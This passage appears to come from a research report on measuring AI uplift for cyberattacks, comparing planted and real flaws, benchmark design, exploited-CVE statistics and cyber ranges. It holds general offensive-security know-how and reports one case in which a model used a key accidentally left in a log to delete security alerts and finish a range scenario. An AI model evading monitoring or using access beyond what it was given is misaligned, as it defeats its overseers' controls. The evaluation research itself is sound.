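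Their breakdown by stage shows more about what real software changes. On the CVE tasks, the agent alone always found the target but completed reconnaissance only 55% of the time, because it relied on a network scanner's summary instead of examining the service to identify the application. When it completed reconnaissance, it picked the right exploit 83% of the time. With human help, it identified the vulnerability in all 11 tasks.

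Choosing an exploit was relatively easy because Gioacchini and colleagues used only CVEs with a ready-made exploit in Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools. Using real software therefore shifted much of the difficulty from understanding a flaw to recognising a product. The tasks were still artificial in other ways, since the agent's instructions described it as a capture-the-flag player and the researchers hid each flag where only a successful attack could reach it.

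These success rates are out of date. Mai and colleagues later ran AutoPenBench's own agent with GPT-5, which solved 15 of the 22 teaching tasks (68%) and 7 of the 11 CVE tasks (64%), counting a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. The gap had almost closed. They suspect that the model already knew the answers, because its training data extend to September 2024, around when the benchmark's creators published the tasks with official solutions. According to He and colleagues, a 2025 system based on an open model that its developers trained further on penetration-testing data had a success rate of 72.72% across the whole benchmark.

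### Planted bugs in software testing

Software-testing researchers have compared planted and natural flaws on a much larger scale. They work with fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of altered inputs and detect crashes. To compare fuzzers, researchers need programs with known bugs, and few such programs exist. LAVA, a tool introduced in 2016, addresses this shortage by automatically adding bugs to existing software. It finds parts of an input that barely affect what the program does, then inserts code that corrupts memory when one of those parts has a particular value.

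*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef et al., 2018) warned that planted bugs may not resemble natural ones, because they don't arise from the pressures of ordinary software development. The LAVA paper had already said that much work remained to make its bugs look more realistic.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found thousands of the planted bugs but none of the 50 or more publicly reported natural bugs in some of the same programs.

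The difference is smaller than the zero suggests. Most of the natural bugs were unlikely to show up without a memory checker, which the researchers had not switched on, and 17 of them were in code that never ran under the test settings. In a later experiment by other researchers, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four natural bugs in one program.

The location of the bugs is stronger evidence. In three programs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. LAVA inserts bugs along a path that the program has already taken in a recorded run, so they tend to be easy to reach. Bundt and colleagues examined two natural bugs in one of these programs and found that, to reach them, a fuzzer would have to get through at least two functions beyond the easily reached code.

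In one experiment, planted bugs exaggerated the benefit of an aid, much as they could in an uplift trial. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs by itself and 655 when the researchers gave it a list of the fixed values in the program's code. Most planted bugs are triggered by such a value, so the list contained many of the values AFL needed. An experimenter who counted only planted bugs would have credited the list with 640 extra finds, even though AFL found no natural bugs with or without it.

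A language model could benefit from planted flaws in a similar way. If it has read many solutions to training machines, it may know where their designers tend to hide passwords, and that knowledge would help less on a server that nobody designed as a challenge. This is an analogy, and no fuzzing experiment shows that it happens.

The findings are also most relevant to zero-day conditions and to machines with custom software, because a fuzzer, too, has to discover the bug. In a one-day condition, how deeply the flaw is buried in the code matters much less. Software also planted most of the bugs in these experiments, whereas people build boot-to-root machines and could hide their flaws better. Bundt and colleagues found that bugs planted by hand were about as hard to find as the better automatically planted ones, but they had only four hand-planted bugs, all in one program.

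### Adding harmless services and removing hints

Making a test host less tidy is easier than removing the guarantee that it can be solved. Mai and colleagues built TermiBench, a benchmark of 510 hosts, to see what happens when the vulnerable service runs alongside others. Each host has one service with a real flaw, taken from a set of 30 CVEs, and up to seven harmless services that are common on the internet. The attacking agent receives only the network range, and instead of finding a flag, it has to obtain a shell, which would let it run commands on the host.

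The researchers attacked 230 of these hosts five times each and counted a host as taken if any attempt succeeded. They compared their own agent, TermiAgent, with two existing ones, VulnBot and an automated version of PentestGPT. The table gives the share of hosts taken. For VulnBot, it combines results from four language models.

| Services on the host | VulnBot | TermiAgent with DeepSeek-V3 | TermiAgent with Qwen3-30B | TermiAgent with GPT-5 |
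|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 57% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 5% | 62% | 40% | 42% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% | 42% | 42% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 52% | 58% | 34% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 48% | 72% | 46% |

VulnBot did worse on crowded hosts, although its percentages rest on only 27 successes. TermiAgent shows no consistent pattern. Its success rate fell with DeepSeek and rose steeply with Qwen, and it is hard to see why seven irrelevant services would make a host easier to attack. One possible reason is that the researchers drew a random sample of 50 hosts at each level above the first, so the mixture of flaws may have varied. (A fourth model's results by number of services don't add up to the total that Mai and colleagues report, so the table omits them.)

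TermiAgent's design probably matters more than the number of services. It keeps its notes in a tree, with a branch for each service, and reads only the branch it is working on. When the researchers made it read all its notes at every step, it failed on 79 of the 118 hosts it had taken over with Qwen, and the largest group of failures was on hosts with eight services. Extra services can therefore hinder one AI system much more than another, and a test on machines with few services would overstate the ability of the more affected system in particular.

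PentestGPT compromised no hosts, but this is weak evidence about the effect of realism. In more than half of its attempts, it issued scanning commands without filling in the target's address, a mistake that would also make it fail on a host with planted flaws.

Mai and colleagues also removed the hints from AutoPenBench's instructions, which had often told the agent where to start or what kind of attack to try. They left only the network range and the goal of getting the flag. TermiAgent's score fell from 15 tasks to 8 with DeepSeek and from 15 to 10 with Qwen. VulnBot's fell from 9 to 3 with DeepSeek and from 7 to 2 with Qwen. The machines and their flaws were unchanged, so these losses of between a third and nearly three-quarters came entirely from removing the hints. Naming the vulnerable product in the briefing may therefore remove much of the realism gained by using real CVEs.

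TermiBench is still artificial in other ways. Every host has exactly one vulnerable service, so a solution is guaranteed. The researchers capped the number of services per host at seven because few home computers run more than that, but a company server may. They recorded whether a shell had root privileges but didn't include a privilege-escalation stage, so their results don't cover the second half of a boot-to-root machine.

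In their survey, He and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag tests tend to overestimate what AI agents can do in the real world. Even if that is right, the tests don't necessarily overestimate uplift. Uplift also depends on how well people do without AI, and the tests may be too easy for them by just as much.

### The case for inventing flaws

Some researchers have good reasons to prefer invented flaws. Someone who writes a flaw, rather than taking a real one as it is, knows exactly what it is and what triggers it, and can produce two versions that differ in a single respect. Bundt and colleagues found that planted bugs were much easier than natural ones, but still argued for keeping them because they take little effort to produce in large numbers and make it possible to compare tools. They proposed planting bugs more realistically, for example further from the code that a program usually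 runs.

A newly invented flaw also cannot be in an AI model's training data, whereas everything about a CVE may be, including working attack code. In a 2026 benchmark listed by He and colleagues, the developers detected 71 cases of memorisation, and success dropped by 29% once they removed those cases.

The advantage lasts only as long as the task stays private. AutoPenBench's teaching tasks were invented, but GPT-5 may have been trained on their published solutions, as well as on solutions to the CVE tasks. The 17 challenges that Tang and colleagues wrote for their competition avoided this problem because they were new.

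Organisers also need to distinguish a model's knowledge of real flaws from its memory of particular training machines. Remembering how a machine works, including where its author put the password, gives a model an advantage it would never have against a real target, whereas it could use a remembered flaw in CUPS against any company still running the vulnerable version. In a one-day trial, knowledge of real flaws is part of the uplift that the organisers want to measure, and replacing the CVE with an invented flaw would remove it.

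The risk of memorisation is therefore more a reason to avoid old machines than to avoid real flaws. An author can install a product with a catalogued flaw on a newly built host, with new passwords and a new route to root, and no model will have seen the result. The case for invented flaws is stronger in zero-day trials, where a model might recall a catalogued flaw instead of discovering it. An unpublished flaw in custom software may be better for these trials, although it brings back the risk that the author has put it somewhere too easy to find.

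## Do the chosen vulnerabilities resemble those that attackers exploit?

A task set of only real CVEs can still be a poor guide to real attacks, because attackers exploit only a small fraction of published CVEs. The security company VulnCheck lists flaws that it has evidence attackers have exploited. According to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the 495 flaws it added in the first half of 2026 equalled 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. At those rates, a random sample of 40 CVEs would contain about one that attackers had exploited, or none.

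Working exploit code is not a reliable sign of real attacks either. In its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), the security company Flashpoint found public or working exploit code for 19% of the 21,667 flaws it collected in the same six months, but it recorded attacks on only 239 flaws. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that a flaw matters to attackers just because somebody has published an exploit for it.

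### How researchers choose the flaws

Researchers mostly pick flaws they can set up and test. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested AI agents on 15 flaws, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. They left out closed-source software, whose flaws are hard to reproduce because a CVE usually becomes public only after the vendor has fixed the flaw. They also dropped open-source flaws they couldn't reproduce, for example because the CVE description was too vague. The final set covers web applications, Python packages and container software, and eight of the 15 flaws are rated high or critical in severity.

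The set is also unusually recent. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public during seven weeks of early 2024, after the training cutoff of GPT-4, the model tested. This protects against memorisation, but the set therefore contains few of the older flaws that attackers also use.

To build *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) started with every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. They kept flaws in web applications that were free, open-source and not tied to one platform such as Windows, and dropped those they couldn't reproduce. The 40 remaining flaws all have severity scores of at least 9.0. Each took 5 to 24 hours of work to set up and exploit, which gives benchmark designers a reason to avoid complicated products.

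The severity requirement may exclude few of the flaws that attackers exploit, because flaws that are easy to exploit tend to score higher and attackers presumably favour them too. The requirement for free software excludes many more, as the lists of exploited flaws show.

Researchers who take tasks from existing collections, as Shen and colleagues did with Vulhub and Hack The Box, are limited to vulnerabilities that other people selected. Vulhub's containers share the kernel of the computer they run on, so kernel flaws, Windows products and network device firmware are hard to include. A Hack The Box machine can meet the platform's standards without containing a flaw that attackers often use. Commercial platforms can at least include Windows, as OffSec does in the Active Directory part of its exam.

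### What attackers exploit

*M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent working on intrusions in 2025. The three flaws Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. These are commercial products that large organisations run on web servers, so they fit CVE-Bench's focus on the web but don't meet its requirement for free, open-source software.

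The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known list of exploited flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. To be added, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* (2026) reports 1,484 entries at the end of 2025. In the vendor breakdown in UZCERT's *CISA KEV catalog expands*, Microsoft has 350 entries, and adding Apple, Cisco, Adobe and Oracle brings the total to 636, or 43% of the catalogue. These companies sell mostly closed-source products, so a benchmark limited to open-source software misses a large part of the list.

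VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) draws on a longer list, the 884 flaws that VulnCheck first saw exploited in 2025, and groups them by type of software. Four of its categories are close enough to CVE-Bench's to compare.

| Type of software | CVE-Bench (40 flaws) | First seen exploited in 2025 (884 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Content management systems, mostly WordPress and its plugins | 12 (30%) | 163 (18%) |
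| AI products | 7 (18%) | 14 (2%) |
| Network edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways | 0 | 191 (22%) |
| Operating systems | 0 | 66 (7%) |

The clearest mismatch is that the tasks include no edge devices. These connect an organisation's network to the internet, so an attacker can reach them from anywhere. According to DomainTools, 22% of the exploited flaws in Verizon's 2025 breach report were in edge devices and remote-access gateways, and 42% were in web applications.

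CVE-Bench's other imbalances have shrunk since 2025. Content management systems accounted for a third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, close to their 30% share of CVE-Bench. The share from AI products rose to 6% (28 of 495). These products included LoLLMs, a program for running language models that accounts for three of CVE-Bench's 40 flaws. A benchmark can therefore become more or less representative after it is built.

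The lists are also selective. CISA established its catalogue for flaws that carry significant risk to the US federal government, according to its *BOD 22-01*. In 2025, CISA added 245 flaws to its catalogue, while VulnCheck added 884 to its own. The gap is especially large for edge devices. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) found that more than three-quarters of 181 exploited edge-device flaws were missing from CISA's catalogue.

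VulnCheck's list also has biases. WordPress security companies look for attacks on WordPress plugins and report them. One of these companies, Patchstack, was the first to report 70 of the 495 flaws in early 2026, so some of the growth in that category may come from closer monitoring. For the same six months, Recorded Future (2026) counted 215 exploited flaws, fewer than half of VulnCheck's total.

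All these lists also give each flaw equal weight, so a plugin flaw that attackers used once counts as much as the SharePoint flaw. A trial organiser who wants to match the harm attackers do would need a count of the break-ins each flaw caused, which a list of flaws cannot provide.

Organisers could also choose flaws using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) treats scores of 0.7 or more as high risk and reports a steep fall in the number of high-scoring flaws that attackers had not yet used. But EPSS is trained on detected attacks, so it probably misses some of the same exploited flaws as the lists do. It also predicts attempts, many of which fail.

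### Most intrusions start some other way

Even a perfect sample of exploited flaws would represent only a minority of intrusions. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches in its data, which run from November 2024 to October 2025, began with an exploited flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, the share was 20% a year earlier, and exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials, which fell to 13%, for the first time in the report's 19 years.

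Mandiant reports almost the same share, 32% of the investigations in which it could identify the way in. It counts only flaws with a CVE identifier, which makes the figure especially relevant to CVE-derived tasks. The next most common routes were:

- voice phishing, in which the attacker talks someone into giving access (11%)
- a foothold left by a different attacker (10%)
- stolen credentials (9%)
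- compromised or malicious websites (8%)
- email phishing (6%)

These shares depend on whose incidents an organisation investigates. In Rapid7's cases from 2025, 43.9% began with a valid account that lacked multi-factor authentication, and 24.6% with an exploited flaw. In Mandiant's cloud cases, exploited flaws accounted for 6%, according to SecurityWeek. A quarter to a third is a reasonable estimate of the share of all intrusions that begin with an exploited flaw, but it would be far too high for attacks on cloud services.

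CVE-derived tasks can't show how much AI helps with attacks that don't exploit software vulnerabilities. For example, an AI model that makes a phone scam more convincing may provide a lot of uplift, but a trial on vulnerable hosts wouldn't measure any of it.

These figures also suggest that a set made only of CVEs may resemble real intrusions less than a mixed set. Mandiant's category of stolen credentials includes passwords that attackers find in exposed databases and code repositories. The password planted on Wifinetic, one of the two machines in Meta's trial, imitates this route. Replacing every such weakness with a CVE would remove the route from the trial.

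However, data on entry routes cover only the start of an intrusion. They don't show how often attackers use a software flaw to gain administrator rights once they are inside, so they don't help in choosing flaws for the privilege-escalation phase.

### When is an old flaw still realistic?

A flaw's publication date alone can't settle whether a task built on it is realistic, because a flaw is useful to an attacker only while some systems still have it. Suppose that a flaw in a web application and a flaw in a home router each affect 10,000 systems when they become public. Five years later, owners have updated 9,900 of the web servers but only 4,000 of the routers, so an attacker can still exploit 100 web servers and 6,000 routers.

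Many organisations patch slowly. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. Network hardware can stay vulnerable much longer. Nearly half of the exploited edge-device flaws that VulnCheck examined were in products that their makers no longer support.

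Attackers use both new and old flaws. Of the 884 that VulnCheck first saw exploited in 2025, 38% had evidence of attacks before publication or within a month after it. Another 36% had none until more than a year after publication, and 13% had none for more than four years. Attacks on a flaw can also continue long after they begin. Trinity Cyber's *Key Vulnerability Trends in 2026* (2026), which draws on attacks that the company blocked, describes heavy use of older flaws with reliable exploit code. But blocked attacks only show what attackers try, and many may target systems that no longer have the flaw.

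The flaws on Antique, the other machine in Meta's trial, probably date from 2002 and 2012. Flaws that old are hard to defend as typical targets, although a printer could go decades without an update.

A flaw's age can also change the uplift. An AI model's training data may include years of discussion about a flaw from 2012, but information about a flaw that became public last week can come only from a web search or from what the user pastes in. A trial that uses only old flaws therefore measures how much a model helps when its training data covers them. Its results may not apply to the 38% of exploited flaws that attackers were already using within a month of publication.

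For recent flaws, a one-day condition may resemble many real attacks. According to Mandiant, at least four groups exploited the SAP flaw before the vendor released a fix in April 2025, and six more did so afterwards. At least two groups exploited the SharePoint flaw before its fix, and three more did so afterwards. In both cases, at least half of the groups that Mandiant tracked may have started with public information about the flaw, much as participants do in a one-day trial.

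### Reweighting the results

If a lab's mix of flaws differs from the attackers' mix, its average uplift can be wrong even when every individual measurement is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises success by 20 percentage points on web flaws and by 5 on network appliance flaws, and that 60% of the flaws attackers use are in web software and 40% in appliances. In a trial with 18 web tasks and 2 appliance tasks, the average uplift would be 18.5 points, but weighting by the attackers' mix gives 14.

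| | Web flaws (uplift 20) | Network appliances (uplift 5) | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's mix | 90% | 10% | 18.5 points |
| Attackers' mix | 60% | 40% | 14 points |

The average uplift for each mix is the sum of the categories' uplifts, each multiplied by that category's share. For the attackers' mix, that is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14, so the plain average across the lab's tasks is 4.5 points too high.

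Organisers can correct this after the trial by giving each task a weight equal to its category's share among attackers divided by its share in the lab. Each web task gets 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, and each appliance task gets 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4. One appliance task then counts as much as six web tasks.

This correction makes the estimate less precise, because two tasks account for 40% of the average. If the uplift measurements for each task are independent and have the same margin of error, the reweighted average of these 20 tasks is only as precise as an unweighted average of 10 tasks. An organiser who knows the attackers' mix in advance would do better to build 12 web tasks and 8 appliance tasks.

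Reweighting cannot make up for a category that is missing from the lab. With no appliance tasks, the trial shows only that web flaws contribute 0.6 × 20 = 12 points to the average. If the uplift on appliances could be between 0 and 30 points, the overall uplift could be between 12 and 24. CVE-Bench has no edge-device tasks, so no weighting of its 40 tasks would show how much AI helps people attack a firewall.

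It also assumes that the tasks in a category are typical of that category. WordPress plugins and SharePoint are both web software, but an attacker can read a plugin's source code and paste it into a chatbot, which is much harder with a closed-source product like SharePoint. If AI helps mainly by reading code, the uplift measured on plugins will overstate the uplift on SharePoint, and giving web tasks the right total weight won't correct that. The organisers would have to split the category and test both kinds.

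The mix of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit may also change. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, so its figures mostly describe what attackers chose without much help from AI. If AI helps far more with web flaws than with appliances, attackers have a reason to switch to web flaws, and an average uplift weighted by their old choices would then be too low. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing the uplift for each category, so that others can reweight the average when the mix changes.

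An organiser could add some of the missing categories. A few firewall vendors sell virtual-machine versions of their products, and a lab with a licence could install an old one. VulnCheck already runs real vulnerable hosts as decoys, and it saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 flaws it added in the first half of 2026 on them. An organiser could start with a list of exploited flaws, divide it by type of software and age, and look for products to install in each group, instead of choosing whatever is free and easy to run.

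## What does a single host leave out that a network contains?

A boot-to-root machine ends at the root flag, but an intruder who controls one computer has often only just started. The data worth stealing may be on another machine that nobody can reach directly from the internet. A trial on a single host therefore doesn't measure how much AI helps with:

- lateral movement, which means using one compromised computer to reach others
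- domain accounts, the logins that work across an organisation's computers, some of which control all of them
- persistence, or keeping access after someone restarts a machine or changes a password
- copying data out of the network
- hiding all of this from the organisation's staff and security software
- coping with defenders who notice and respond.

How much it matters to leave out the later stages of an attack depends on whether AI helps as much with them as with entry. Suppose AI raises the share of people who take over the first host from 20% to 50%, and that without AI, 10% of those people go on to steal the data. Without AI, the whole attack succeeds for 2% of people. With AI, it succeeds for 5% if AI doesn't help after entry, and for 20% if AI also raises the later success rate to 40%. A trial on the first host would measure an uplift of 30 percentage points in both cases, but the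 uplift for the whole attack would be 3 points in the first case and 18 in the second.

### The same flaw on Stratosphere and at Equifax

CVE-2017-5638 is a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications, that lets an outsider run commands on the web server. It is the way into Stratosphere, a Hack The Box machine. In 2017 attackers also used it to break into Equifax, one of the three big US credit reporting companies.

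On Stratosphere, the flaw gives the player a foothold under the website's account. The player then uses a password stored in a database to log in as an ordinary user, and gets root through a script that this user may run with the administrator's rights. The task ends when the player submits two flags.

*Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructs the Equifax attack from the company's documents and interviews with its staff. Unidentified people began scanning for the Struts flaw two days after a government agency publicised it in March 2017. They found it on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports, used an exploit to get in, and confirmed that they could run commands. At that stage they had got as far as a player with a foothold on Stratosphere, and they had taken no data.

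The damage began on 13 May, in what Equifax officials described as a separate incident. Attackers entered the same website and searched the databases behind it. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords in a store of personal data, and used them to reach 48 unrelated databases beyond the website's 3. They ran about 9,000 queries and removed the results in small amounts over encrypted connections, so that the transfers looked like normal traffic. This went on for about 76 days and exposed the personal information of at least 145.5 million people.

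| | Stratosphere | Equifax |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Apache Struts flaw | Apache Struts flaw |
| What the stored passwords opened | Another account on the same machine | 48 more databases |
| Goal | Two flags | Personal data of millions of people |
| Concealment | Not needed | Encrypted connections and small transfers |
| What ended the attack | The player reached root | Equifax took the website offline |

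Attackers found stored passwords both on Stratosphere and in Equifax's network. Stratosphere has few places to try a password, but at Equifax the attackers had to work out which systems the passwords opened and which of those held anything valuable. An AI model might help a lot with that, because it can read through unfamiliar data quickly.

The attack also lasted so long partly because the defenders made a mistake. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack, but a digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected. When staff replaced the certificate on 29 July, they saw suspicious commands and blocked the addresses that sent them. The next day they noticed more suspicious activity and took the website offline, which ended the attack, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report*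 (2018). If the certificate had been valid, the same attackers might have had days instead of weeks, and any help with working faster or hiding better would have made much more difference to them.

Stratosphere also requires privilege escalation, which the Equifax attackers apparently didn't need. GAO describes none on the web server, where being able to run commands was enough to query the databases. A participant who gains a foothold but never reaches root has failed half of a boot-to-root task, but may have enough access to do serious harm on a real network. Requiring the root flag can therefore overstate what an attacker needs on the first host, even though the task leaves out everything that happens on the others.

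The Equifax breach is only one case, and an unusually large one. GAO also relied on the company's own account and did not independently check its security controls.

### Ranges add hosts before they add defenders

Cyber ranges test some of the later stages. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

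AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment.

The Last Ones has many hosts, but like a boot-to-root machine, it had no active defenders or defensive tools when AISI ran these tests. Models were also not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access.

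AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is much better protected. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for corporate, management and research systems, restricted administrator access and software that detects attacks on individual computers. AISI did not plant a route through it. Models had to gain control of the research network's Windows systems and prove it with a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password.

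According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

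This is strong evidence that AI agents can now do much of what a single host leaves out, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists AISI's own caveats:

- AISI disabled the models' safeguards.
- The security software ran automatically, and no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them.
- One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well inside the simulation.
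- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftovers from years of use.
- A badly configured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the hosts that faced the outside.

The router mistake let the models skip most of what a boot-to-root machine tests. They still had no login details, but they did not have to take over an outer host first, so their success is mainly evidence about what the models can do after entry.

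The lack of human defenders limits the result more than the other conditions do. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, said the tests provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. That would give a company's on-duty staff a long time to notice an intruder, although some companies, such as Equifax, have taken much longer.

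Even automatic defences can change the result. In one scenario on OpenAI's own ranges, security software temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many alerts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model gained higher privileges in early attempts, but the alerts prevented it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and collected the flag. Once OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model could no longer complete the scenario. It would presumably have passed without the alerts.

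### Do results on hosts predict results on networks?

If people or models that did well on hosts also did well on networks, organisers could run the cheaper test and infer the result of the expensive one. The GPT-5.3-Codex card has scores for one model on both kinds of task:

- It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, the set of real web-application flaws. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks in the zero-day condition, without giving the model the applications' source code.
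- It passed 80% of OpenAI's range scenarios, or 12 of 15.
- It solved none of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks designed by the security company Irregular.

CyScenarioBench is meant to be closer to a real campaign than most ranges. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company studies real incidents, maps the choices the attackers faced, and builds new networks around those choices. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who may fall for a deception. Irregular keeps the tasks private to prevent memorisation.

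The three scores come from one model, so they can't establish a steady decline from single applications to networks to full campaigns, or show how host scores relate to network scores. To find out, researchers would need to test many models, or many people, with a range of host scores and check whether those who do better on hosts also do better on networks.

The two scores are also calculated differently. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI averaged the results of three attempts at each task. On the ranges, it gave the model 16 attempts at each scenario and recorded a pass if any of them worked. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score about 10% under the first rule and about 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶) under the second. The 80% on the ranges could therefore come from a model that fails most of its attempts.

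Adding the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to the comparison doesn't help much. It scored 87% on CVE-Bench and passed 8 of the 15 range scenarios (53%). The newer model scored 3 points higher on CVE-Bench and 27 points higher on the ranges. CVE-Bench had little room to show a difference between the models because both scored close to the maximum.

Irregular has since published more scores, which allow a slightly better comparison. The company also tests models on short tasks that each cover one skill. The OpenAI card gives results for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two later models.

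| Model | Network attack tasks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evading defences | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

Scores on two of the three kinds of short task rose along with scores on full scenarios, as one would expect if the skills carry over. But the scores come from three successive models from one company, and almost anything that improves with each release would show the same pattern. GPT-5.3-Codex was also tested on only a subset of the tasks, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with the others.

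The gap between two models on short tasks is a poor predictor of the gap between them on networks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were 6 points apart on short network attack tasks, but on the Zero Energy network, one failed every time and the other succeeded in every completed run.

Short tasks can rank models differently than range scenarios do. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the older model, scored 100% on Irregular's network attack tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86%. On the 11 OpenAI range scenarios that both models attempted, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed 7. Irregular ran the two models with different agent software, which may explain part of the reversal.

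Networks aren't always the harder test either. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on breaking into real web applications and on spreading through eight simulated company networks with 156 hosts. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex agent, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. For each web application, it received only an address and had to find hidden pages and flaws, including some flaws that were not yet public. When told which pages were vulnerable and what kind of flaw each had, it solved 33.0% of the web tasks. Similar hints about the networks raised its score there to 46.3%. The information a system is given can therefore affect its score as much as the number of hosts does.

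All these results are for AI working alone. Even if agents' scores on hosts closely predicted their scores on networks, uplift on one might not predict uplift on the other. Irregular says it wants CyScenarioBench to show how much models help inexperienced attackers, but its published scores are for models working alone. AISI did not measure help to humans on Zero Energy.

### One target or a whole domain

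A single host also removes the choice of where to attack. Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz tested how much this choice matters to AI agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes the ten websites they built to imitate weaknesses behind real incidents, such as an exposed database and a flawed login system.

When the researchers directed the agents to one website at a time, each model solved the same nine of the ten. They then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the websites and told them to look for vulnerabilities anywhere on it. The agents often found several flags but no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between sites and tended not to follow up promising leads, whereas the human tester concentrated on the parts that looked interesting.

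The websites and flaws were the same in both conditions, so the loss came from having to choose targets. A single-host uplift trial could therefore overstate or understate the uplift. It will overstate it if participants rely on an AI model that is bad at choosing targets. It could understate it if participants choose the targets and the AI does the detailed work, because they may make up for each other's weaknesses. Wiz didn't test people working with AI, so its results don't settle which is more likely.

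Wiz also describes an investigation of a real incident in which an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how the attacker had got in. A human investigator then found it in about five minutes. The agent had started with a handful of directories from a small search and never looked beyond them. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human had watched the agent fail and began with a much larger search. Still, it shows that a narrow starting point can mislead an agent. A boot-to-root machine doesn't test for this, because the narrow starting point it provides is always the right one.

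Wiz's directed and broad tests both used separate websites, so neither involved moving from one compromised computer to another. The models Wiz tested are also about a year older than those that solved Zero Energy, which had no planted route. Newer agents may be much better at choosing where to look.

### When one host is enough

One host is enough to measure whether AI helps people break into a computer and become its administrator, since both happen on that computer. Single hosts are especially useful for trials with novices. No novice in Meta's trial reached root, and nearly everyone in RAND's trial failed the harder chains. In a 32-step range, most novices would probably stop within the first few steps, and the remaining steps would provide no information about uplift.

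A range would also take far more of the participants' time. Meta's 62 participants spent 124 hours in total attacking machines. If 62 people each spent 20 hours on The Last Ones, that would be 1,240 hours, and many would still not finish.

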